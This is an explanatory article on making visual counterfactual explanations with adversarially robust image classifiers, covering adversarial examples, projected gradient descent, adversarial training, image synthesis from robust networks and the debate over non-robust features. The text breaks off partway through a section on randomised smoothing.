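# Using robust image classifiers to make counterfactual explanations

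## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and robust training

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using labelled photographs. A person can learn very little from reading the weights about why a particular photograph received its label.

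Counterfactual explanations start from the input instead, and show what would have to change for the classifier to give it a different label. If a classifier labels a photograph "cougar", a visual counterfactual for "cheetah" is a second picture, as close to the first as possible, that the classifier labels "cheetah". A person can compare the two pictures to see what changed. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) makes this change from cougar to cheetah using a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

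How much people can learn from comparing the two pictures depends on how engineers trained the classifier. The pictures usually look identical with an ordinary classifier, but people can usually see the differences with a robust one, meaning a classifier whose answer rarely changes when the input changes slightly.

### The loan applicant and the formula

Counterfactual explanations come as much from data protection law as from computer science. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a company could give a customer without disclosing how its software works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. This explains the refusal, may give the applicant grounds for a complaint, and gives them an income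 to aim for.

A counterfactual explanation, in this sense, is a statement of what the result would have been if certain inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. It describes the decision system, not the world. If a bank's software rated applicants higher for being Capricorns, "you were refused because you are not a Capricorn" would be a correct explanation of its decision.

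Finding the alternative input is a search problem. In the notation of Boreiko and colleagues, who restate it for images, the search is:

minimise over x:  L(k, f(x)) + λ · d(x₀, x)

Here x₀ is the original input, such as the loan application or the photograph, and x is the replacement that the search varies. The classifier is f, and f(x) is its list of probabilities for x. The target class k is "loan granted" or "cheetah". L is the loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives k. It is large when that probability is low and falls to zero as the probability approaches one. The distance d measures how far x is from x₀, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. For the loan applicant, an income of £31,000 would be close to the original but leave the loss high, while £90,000 would reduce the loss but be further from the original than necessary. With a suitable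 λ, the minimum is near £45,000.

Wachter and colleagues themselves attached λ to the first term, which they wrote as the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, and raised λ until the output was close enough to the target. The trade-off is the same, but raising λ has the opposite effect. Either way, the search resembles training, except that it varies the example and keeps the weights fixed.

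The formula can return an impossible input, as one of the researchers' tests showed. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. One white student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39.0 and a predicted result slightly above the mean. The search for the nearest student with a predicted result exactly at the mean returned a grade average of 3.0, the same exam score and a race of 0.3. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed black students to white every time, which exposed a bias in the network.

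### The same search produces adversarial examples

This kind of answer is normal with photographs. Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had solved almost the same problem for a different purpose in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where r is the change to the image, l is the target label and c serves the same function as λ, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average change was 0.0065 on that scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The altered pictures looked unchanged, and the network labelled every one shown in the paper "ostrich".

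They named such inputs adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, although a person would still label them as before. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) includes the condition about human labels in its formal definition, which requires that an ideal judge would still place the altered image in its original class.

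Wachter and colleagues described the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image as "a counterfactual by a different name". They also warned that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain decisions about images. In Freiesleben's version of the loan case, from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), an applicant could obtain the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer outstanding loan, or by inventing two pets on the application form. Both answers solve the same optimisation problem, but Freiesleben holds that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in their relation to the true label and in how close they must stay to the original.

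An adversarial example is useless as an explanation. When Augustin and colleagues ran the search on an ordinary classifier, they obtained very high confidence in the target class almost at once, but the image had changed only by fine-grained noise. Boreiko and colleagues found the same with an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard network design, and saw meaningful changes only when they switched to robust versions of it. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that a noise pattern cannot show a user whether the classifier has learned the right features for a class, such as the shape of a cheetah rather than the grass behind it.

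### Input gradients and projected gradient descent

The input gradient shows how to change each pixel during the search. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which a score, such as the logarithm of the probability of "cheetah", would rise or fall if that value increased by a tiny amount. Together, these rates give the direction in which changing the pixels alters the score fastest. Backpropagation computes them efficiently, just as it computes the corresponding rates for the weights during training.

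A single gradient step can be enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient of the loss for the correct label and moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They attribute this to many small changes adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, moving every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so movements too small to see can add up to a very large change in the score.

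Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the one step with many shorter ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here, ∇ₓL is the input gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ, and α is the step size. The projection Π pulls the image back if a step takes it outside the perturbation budget ε, the largest total change allowed.

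For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they use a step of 2 and a budget of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to 108. The computer recalculates the gradient before each step because the network responds differently to the altered image than to the original.

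This version limits each pixel value separately. Other versions limit the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The projection then shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. The choice of distance strongly affects the resulting pictures. As written, the step increases the loss for the correct label, which pushes the image towards any wrong answer. To reach a chosen target class, the search increases the score of that class instead.

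PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how far it falls short by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that a much worse change would be hard to find by following gradients, an assumption their training method depends on.

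### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst nearby version of each one:

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The weights are θ, x is a training photograph with correct label y, and E denotes the average over the training data. The change δ may be anything that keeps the changed photograph inside a ball of radius ε around the original. The label y stays the same for every δ, which teaches the classifier that changes of that size should not affect its prediction.

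Adversarial training has two nested loops. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to alter each photograph in a small batch so that the loss rises. The outer loop then takes one ordinary training step, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. PGD must compute new attacks for the next batch because the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps per photograph, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, each adjustment of the weights requires seven extra gradient computations.

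Mądry and colleagues also tried training on examples from the one-step attack, which takes less computation than PGD. With a large perturbation budget, the network learned to withstand that attack but showed no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained with PGD could end up assigning every image to one class.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, usually called clean accuracy. In the table, Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad animal classes. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker may alter every test image within a budget.

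| Experiment | Training budget ε | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 per pixel value | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Augustin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 (Euclidean) | 96.2% | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| Augustin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (Euclidean) | 96.2% | 90.8% | 70.4% |
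| Augustin and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 (Euclidean) | 96.6% | 93.5% | 47.7% |

The ordinary classifiers of Augustin and colleagues scored 0.0% under the same attacks, so the gain is large. The two middle rows, which share an attack budget of 0.5, show that a larger training budget increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy further.

Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it must for an artificial dataset. Each example has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many others that lean very slightly towards the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. An attacker who can shift every feature by twice that slight lean can make the weak features lean away from the label, so the same average is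 almost always wrong. On this dataset, no classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered examples can exceed 19% under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on real image collections, because near-identical pictures with different labels are so rare that the test sets contain none.

Later results tend to support the reply, at least for small images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack, using 300 million synthetic training images. But *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial loss of accuracy in robust ImageNet classifiers compared with ordinary networks of the same design, and puts their clean accuracy at between 50% and 84%. One of the better robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*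 (2026) classifies 79.1% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 53.1% under attack. Anyone who wants readable counterfactuals directly from a classifier therefore generally has to accept lower accuracy.

### The basic recipe

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust ImageNet classifier that was only 45% accurate, but still produced images that resembled the requested classes. Their procedure for turning a photograph of one thing into an image of another is the basic method, given here with their ImageNet settings.

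1. Take a robust classifier. Theirs was a ResNet-50 after adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 3.
2. Choose a starting image, x₀.
3. Choose a target class, k.
4. Set a budget ε for the total change. They allowed 60, twenty times the training budget.
5. Climb the score of the target class with PGD. At each step, compute the input gradient of that score, move the pixels a short way along it and pull the image back if it has left the budget or the range of valid pixel values. They took 80 steps of size 1.
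6. Check that the classifier now assigns k, then compare the new image with x₀. Subtracting one from the other gives a map of where the changes lie.

The budget for altering images is much larger than the budget for training. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a training budget of 3 changes each color value by about 2 levels out of 255, while a budget of 60 changes it by about 39. Tsipras and colleagues also used a much larger budget for altering images on Restricted ImageNet, 40 compared with 1 for training. They note that training against changes of the larger size is impossible, because such changes can turn a picture into a real instance of another class. Adversarial training therefore gives no guarantee about images altered this much, and the evidence that they look like the target class is experimental.

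## Turning one object into another with a single robust classifier

The experiments began as a by-product of a 2018 paper that Tsipras and colleagues wrote mainly to show that robustness can reduce accuracy. Their artificial dataset serves that purpose, but they also looked at adversarial examples for robust classifiers when the perturbation budget is large. In 2019 the same group, at MIT, used these observations to generate and edit pictures and to study the features inside a classifier.

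### Adversarial examples that look like another class

Tsipras and colleagues started from test images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They ran PGD without a target class, so each image moved towards whichever wrong class the gradient led to. For each dataset, they attacked an ordinary network and two robust ones, one trained with a limit on the change to each pixel and the other with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. They allowed the same maximum perturbation for all three networks.

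The altered images from the ordinary networks looked like the originals with noise added. Those from the robust networks had recognisable features of another class, and many could pass as examples of it. On a slide from the same year, Mądry shows an image of a primate changed to look like a bird.

As on Restricted ImageNet, most of the budgets were far larger than in training. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean budget was 4.7, fifteen times the training budget of 0.314. On the digits, it was 4, compared with 1.5 in training. Only the per-pixel limit on digits stayed the same, at 0.3 of the brightness range.

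At the time, the pictures mattered to a debate about the security of defences against adversarial examples. Some defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless to attackers, who could still succeed by other means. Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training is probably not one of these, because the gradient still carries information if following it eventually turns a picture into one of another class.

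They also blended each original with its altered version in varying proportions and got a fairly smooth transition from one class to the other. Until then, such transitions had mostly come from image generators such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce pictures and a second to tell them from real photographs. The researchers conjectured, but did not test, that the resemblance arises because adversarial training also sets two optimisations against each other.

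Others had seen a similar effect on simpler images. Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large input gradients during training and found that targeted adversarial examples of digits and characters resembled the target class. They also cite a 2015 talk in which Goodfellow reported the same for a different type of classifier, trained on digits without any defence. So adversarial training is not the only way to get the effect. The 2018 paper extended the effect to colour photographs. It presents example pictures but does not measure how often the change succeeds or test the images with viewers.

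### One classifier for several image tasks

Santurkar and colleagues made the change deliberate by choosing the target class. They used one robust ResNet-50 for each dataset, with standard settings, and picked their test images at random rather than showing only the successes. In their main illustration, they pushed each of several photographs towards several classes in turn, and each result resembles the requested class.

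These pictures are not minimal changes, however. For this illustration the researchers took 500 steps of size 1 with a budget of 300. That budget is hardly a limit, because with pixel values from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels is at most 194 away from any other picture. The illustration shows where the gradient of a robust classifier leads, but it cannot show how small a change would have been enough to change the label, which an explanation like the one in the loan example needs to show.

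The budget of 60 in the basic recipe comes from a different task, image-to-image translation, which aims to move a picture from one category to another while keeping the rest the same. The researchers trained a separate robust classifier for each of three pairs: horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter landscapes. Raising the score of the other category changed colours, textures and stripes. The training photographs did not have to come in matched pairs, such as the same valley in both seasons, because a classifier only has to tell the two groups apart.

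That is also a weakness, since a classifier can tell two groups apart by the wrong features. One of the researchers' horse and zebra classifiers relied on the background, and its translations failed. They expected harder datasets to force a classifier to learn more detail.

Creating a picture from nothing requires a starting point. PGD always gives the same result from the same start, so variety has to come from random starting images, or seeds. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues computed the average training image and how the pixel values vary together around it. They drew seeds from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance:

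x₀ ~ N(μᵧ, Σᵧ)

For the larger images they did this at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the result. A seed therefore has typical colours and a coarse layout for its class, but no fine detail. From these seeds, 60 steps with a budget of 40 produced pictures of ImageNet classes such as house finches, armadillos and cliffs. Some of the colour and layout in these pictures comes from the averages of the training photographs and not from the classifier's gradient, which matters when using them as evidence about the classifier.

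Sketches avoid this problem. A graduate student with no training in art drew several animals by hand, and the researchers ran PGD from each drawing towards a chosen class. The resulting images kept each drawing's main characteristics and gained fine details of the animal. The drawings had none of this detail, so it must have come from the classifier.

They could also confine the changes to one part of a picture. To repair a photograph, they blanked out a square patch and solved:

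minimise over x′:  L(x′, y) + λ · ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

Here x is the damaged photograph and y is its true label. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the second term penalises only changes outside the patch. Many repairs came close to the original. Some differed from it but were still plausible, and some were clearly wrong. The method supplied something that fits the label, so even a plausible repair may not show what was there.

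They also used the same approach to sharpen small images. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard measure of closeness to the true high-resolution photograph rose only slightly, from 21.30 with ordinary enlargement to 21.53. But their pictures looked much sharper, especially in the areas that mattered for the label.

### Two quality scores that disagree

Santurkar and colleagues used two automatic scores to compare their generated pictures with those of other systems. Both scores depend on Inception, an image classifier trained by others. The Inception Score is high when Inception is confident about each picture and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares Inception's internal features across the generated pictures with those across real photographs. A lower FID is better because it means the two sets are more alike.

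| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | not reported |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier did better than BigGAN, the leading GAN of the time, on one score and much worse on the other. The comparison is slightly uneven because BigGAN's images were 256 pixels wide and the classifier's were 224. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier had the lower Inception Score.

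The researchers explain this by how they made the pictures. A picture made by increasing a classifier's score is essentially an adversarial example, which often fools other classifiers too. Inception is therefore likely to be very confident about such pictures, and that confidence raises the Inception Score. A GAN trains its generator until a second network can no longer tell the pictures from real ones, which is much closer to what FID measures.

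Agreement between two classifiers with similar training is weak evidence that a visual counterfactual looks right to people. Suppose someone uses one classifier to turn a cougar into a cheetah, and a second classifier confidently labels the result a cheetah. The picture may now have convincing spots, or both classifiers may be responding to a pattern that a person would not notice or would not count as part of a cheetah. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, his slides for a talk on these papers, Mądry attributes the shared errors to the data. He argues that features belong to datasets, so different networks trained on the same dataset tend to pick up the same ones.

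The method is interesting for what its images reveal about the classifier. It is outdated as a way to generate images, because diffusion models have replaced GANs as the leading image generators and nobody would choose a robust classifier for quality alone.

The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used could make recognisable pictures even though its accuracy was only 45%. This is possible because ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and a network that confuses them loses accuracy even if it represents fur, ears and snouts well. But explanations from this classifier describe a network that is wrong more often than right, and a more accurate one might rely on other features.

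### Looking at single features inside the classifier

All the pictures so far were made by raising the score of a whole class. Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*, worked with the layer just before the class scores. At that layer, a network like ResNet-50 has reduced the image x to a list of numbers called its representation, written R(x). Each number is the strength of one internal feature. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these strengths, so the final decision depends on the image only through these numbers.

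In an ordinary network, the representation is easy to manipulate. The researchers took two unrelated photographs and changed the first, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network's last layer received nearly the same representation for both.

They then tried the same with a robust network and no practical limit on the change:

minimise over δ:  ‖R(x₀ + δ) − R(x_target)‖

The search changes a starting image x₀ until its representation is close to that of a target image, without comparing their pixels. After 10,000 steps, the starting image looked like the target, whether the search began with another photograph or random noise. This worked even for kinds of images absent from the network's training data. A robust network trained on the animals of Restricted ImageNet produced recognisable reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images, which include trucks.

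The experiment gives a reason to expect counterfactual changes to be visible. If two images with similar representations must also look similar, an image can only get a very different score by changing in ways that people can see. But the demonstration covers only the examples in the figures, not every image. The experiment also supported later work on image generation by Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who used robust representations in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* to make it easier to train a network that turns representations back into pictures.

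To find out what a single number in the list stands for, the MIT group used 200 steps of gradient ascent to raise that number alone. Different starting images developed the same kind of pattern in a robust network, but barely changed in an ordinary one. According to the labels on Mądry's slides, one feature produced something like long fish and another produced insect legs. As a check, the researchers looked up the test photographs in which each feature was naturally strongest, and found the same content. This check matters more than the generated pictures alone, because the test photographs had not been optimised.

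Raising one feature without limit would eventually overwhelm the rest of the photograph, so *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations* stops raising the chosen feature once it is the strongest in the whole representation. The objective becomes zero at that point, so there is no gradient to follow. The researchers used this rule to add "stripes", a feature they had selected, and "red limbs", one they had drawn at random. They named both features after seeing the results. An added feature emerges gradually, so a user can also stop sooner for a weaker effect.

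The group's blog post *Robustness Beyond Security* points out that the stripes appeared mostly on the animals and not on the background. The formula doesn't specify where the stripes should go, so the gradient must depend on what is already in each part of the picture.

The paper's most direct attempt at explanation uses the same tool on mistakes. Because a class score is a weighted sum, the contribution of each feature to the predicted class c is simple to compute:

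contribution of feature i = R(x)ᵢ · Wᵢ꜀

Here Wᵢ꜀ is the weight that the last layer gives to feature i for class c. The researchers took photographs the classifier had misclassified, found the features that contributed most to each wrong answer, and strengthened them in the picture. In one, a monkey's ear turned into a dog's eye. In another, empty space between objects turned into a dog's face. In a third, the heads of two fish became the eyes of a frog, and a reed became its mouth.

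Such a picture can make a baffling mistake understandable at a glance, but it exaggerates the reasons for the answer that the classifier gave. The equivalent for the loan applicant would be a list of changes that make the refusal more certain. A counterfactual would instead change the monkey photograph until the classifier stopped answering "dog".

### The argument against added image priors

Researchers had made attractive pictures from classifiers without robust training well before 2018. Their search included an image prior, which is an extra rule or model that favours natural-looking pictures. The MIT group's main argument for robust classifiers is that these priors make the pictures hard to interpret.

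Priors prevent the kind of noise familiar from adversarial examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that simply optimising an image to excite part of an ordinary network fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns. They trace these patterns partly to the way networks shrink an image between layers, which puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient. They arrange the remedies by strength.

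A weak remedy is to blur the image during the search or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest option is a learned prior, such as an image generator that can produce only realistic pictures. This gives the most lifelike results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may no longer be clear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

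*Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations* builds on this warning to argue that an explanation has to show what drives the network's decision. An ordinary network responds to patterns that people cannot see, so a prior that removes them from the picture hides part of what drives the decision. A strong prior can also add things that the network never learned. For example, a generator used to guide a search for "cheetah" has learned to draw cheetahs with spots and tear marks, and it may add both even if the classifier responds only to yellow grass. Someone who sees the spots would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them.

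Model-faithfulness, as the paper calls it, means that the person making the picture adds no information at that stage beyond what the classifier provides. The paper proposes putting the constraint into training instead. A robust classifier has already learned to ignore small changes, so plain gradient ascent gives a readable picture without having to suppress them. Mądry (2020) put the point more strongly in the talk *Why Do Our Models Learn?*. If an ordinary network uses features that make no sense to people, a faithful explanation won't make sense to them either, and one that does must have left something out.

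The argument is strong, but it applies to the robust network rather than the ordinary one. Adversarial training is a prior about which features a classifier may use, as the MIT group acknowledges. It produces a network with different weights and, on ImageNet, lower accuracy. In this paper the robust ResNet-50 labelled 57.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary one. The pictures are faithful to the robust network, so a hospital or bank that already runs an ordinary network would learn from them about a classifier it does not use.

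A picture of a maximised feature, made with or without a prior, is also limited evidence of how a network works. The page *Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises later work in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built accurate networks with almost arbitrary feature visualisations. In such a network, the picture may have no meaningful connection to how the network processes images. The result shows that someone can design a network to produce misleading visualisations, but it doesn't show that adversarial training leads to them. It is still a good reason to insist on checks like the one against untouched test photographs.

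Priors have meanwhile become more effective. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports high-quality pictures from networks trained only to discriminate, using suitable priors on the optimisation and without training a generator. Good pictures therefore do not require robust training. However, the MIT group objects to using such pictures as explanations, and making them look better does not address that objection. If anything, it makes the mistake easier to make, because viewers cannot tell which parts of a convincing picture came from the prior.

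### What the papers claimed about explanation

The original papers claimed little about explanation, though later research on the subject relies heavily on them. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that large adversarial changes hint at how a classifier makes its predictions. The image synthesis paper is about generating images and hardly discusses explanation. *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations* presents its strengthened features as plausible causes of a mistake.

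The blog post *Robustness Beyond Security* is more cautious still, warning that such pictures give only a local view of a complicated network, and that a feature the network is sensitive to is not necessarily the cause of its decision. For example, the picture of the monkey shows that making its ear more like a dog's eye would raise the score for "dog", but not that the ear caused the mistake. To show that, one would have to cover or replace the ear and see whether the classifier then answered correctly, and the paper reports no such test.

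Mądry's slides use the word "counterfactual" for this analysis, under the heading "Useful tool(?)". The question mark was fair, because none of the three papers includes a search for the smallest change that would alter a decision or a study asking people what they could learn from the pictures.

In *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021) used a robust ResNet-50 released by the MIT group specifically to explain errors. They separated two questions that the earlier work had treated as one. They pushed the picture further towards the wrong label to see why the classifier made a mistake, and towards the right label to see what could have corrected it. The second change is the counterfactual in the sense of the loan example. They kept the change small, with a budget of 12 instead of 60, so that the original object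 stayed recognisable.

The classifier mistook a sidewinder, a desert rattlesnake, for a horned viper in one photograph. Pushing the picture towards "horned viper" made the spikes above the eyes more pronounced, while pushing it towards "sidewinder" made the blotches on the skin stronger. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis concluded that the classifier links horned vipers with horn-shaped eyes, and that the sidewinder's pointed eyes caused the mistake. The classifier also got a picture of a suspension bridge wrong, and pushing that picture towards the correct class made the cable more prominent.

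Both readings are plausible, and a developer could act on them, for example by adding photographs of sidewinders seen from the front. But smaller changes are also harder to see. The researchers magnified the differences fivefold to display them, and the blotches on the snake were very diffuse, which they took as a sign that the classifier does not distinguish the two species well.

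## Why the changes are visible in a robust classifier and not in an ordinary one

The blotches on the sidewinder were faint, but people could recognise them as snake markings. With an ordinary classifier, the same search usually produces only noise. Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial dataset to give one of the earliest explanations for this difference.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

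Each example in the dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With 10,000 weak features, the features of an example are:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x₁₀₀₀₁ ~ N(0.03 · y, 1)

The first feature is the strong one. Each of the others is almost useless alone, because its mean is only 0.03 from zero in the direction of the label and its standard deviation is 1. Its sign therefore matches the label just 51.2% of the time.

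The sum of the weak features predicts the label more accurately than the strong feature does. For an example with the label +1, the sum has a mean of 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is negative only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. Its sign is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. Training that rewards only accuracy will produce a classifier that relies on the sum.

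Suppose an attacker may shift every feature by 0.06. This shift is tiny compared with the natural spread of a weak feature, but it moves the sum by 600, from an average of 300 to an average of −300. The sum is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged. To flip it, the attacker would have to move the feature by more than 1, about 17 times as far.

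Adversarial training on this dataset removes the weak features from the classifier. In a linear classifier, a feature helps against an attacker only if the average of the feature times the label y is larger than the shift the attacker may make. That average is 0.03 for a weak feature, which is below the allowed shift of 0.06, and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, with a slightly larger average for the weak features (0.04 for 10,000 features). Adversarial training gave every weak feature a weight of zero, and the classifier was right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

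The ordinary classifier's answer on a typical example changes if each weak feature shifts by slightly more than 0.03, which nobody looking at the features would notice. Changing the robust classifier's answer requires moving the strong feature across zero, which is easy to see. But this counterfactual contains no information about the 10,000 weak features, so anyone who used it to explain the ordinary classifier would name the wrong feature.

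The contrast depends on setting a separate limit on how much each feature can change. In Euclidean distance, shifting 10,000 features by 0.03 each is a change of length 3, while moving the strong feature from 1 to 0 is a change of length 1. By that measure, the ordinary classifier is harder to fool. The dataset shows how robustness can make changes visible, but it does not prove that this happens under every distance measure.

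Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. When they trained a classifier in the ordinary way on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

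### Useful features that people cannot see

Whether photographs contain anything like the weak features is an empirical question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the dataset. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, they measure:

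usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

usefulness under attack = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is robust if its usefulness stays above zero under attack, and non-robust otherwise. In the artificial dataset, the sum of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 after scaling, and the strong feature has 0.90. When an attacker can shift each feature by 0.06, the usefulness of the sum drops to −0.95, while that of the strong feature drops only to 0.84. Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, whether they are visible, such as an ear, or patterns that nobody can see.

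To test this on photographs, the researchers built new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the first, they paired each training photograph with another chosen at random. They altered the random photograph until a robust network's representation of it matched that of the original, and gave the result the original's label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way classified the unaltered test photographs well and kept good accuracy under attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's representation, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

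This suggests that vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data, not only from the training method. Adversarial training still contributed, because it produced the robust network used to filter the pictures.

In their second experiment, they chose a new label for each photograph and made an imperceptible change that caused an ordinary network to give that label. They then trained a new network on the changed photographs with the new labels. To a person, this training set looks mislabelled, since a picture of a frog might be labelled as a truck. Surprisingly, the new network still reached good accuracy on the original test photographs, where frogs were labelled as frogs and trucks as trucks. Only the imperceptible changes could have taught it to recognise trucks correctly, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real trucks.

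If this is right, the noise in an ordinary classifier's counterfactual can contain patterns that correlate with the label, which supports Mądry's point that an explanation can be faithful and still make no sense to people. But the experiment does not show that all such noise is like this. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. A network trained on these examples cannot learn to classify real photographs.

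In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in a linear model that tells frogs from trucks. He found hardly any among the basic patterns of variation in the photographs, because patterns that were easy to attack also tended not to be very useful. But he could make a useful, non-robust feature by adding together all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, much as in the artificial dataset.

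Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A robust, useful feature mixed with a useless one that is easy to attack meets the definition, even though the useful part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that such mixtures could not explain their results. In one version of the mislabelled set, each original class always received the same new label. If attacks had altered only the useless part of a mixture, the new network would have learned to connect the visible frog with the label "truck" and would have failed on the test set, but it did not fail.

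### Readable changes without adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the input gradients of their networks as pictures, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Researchers now call the first kind "perceptually aligned gradients", and many use the same term for the morphed images produced by following them.

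Adversarial training might have had this effect through some peculiarity of training on PGD attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked this with randomised smoothing, another way of making a classifier robust. A smoothed classifier averages the output of a base network f over many noisy copies of a picture:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

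Their base network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with random noise added, but not on adversarial examples. In the main experiment, the noise had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5, or half the brightness range. They ran PGD for 300 steps, limiting the total change to a Euclidean distance of 40 and averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. They chose the starting photographs and target classes at random.

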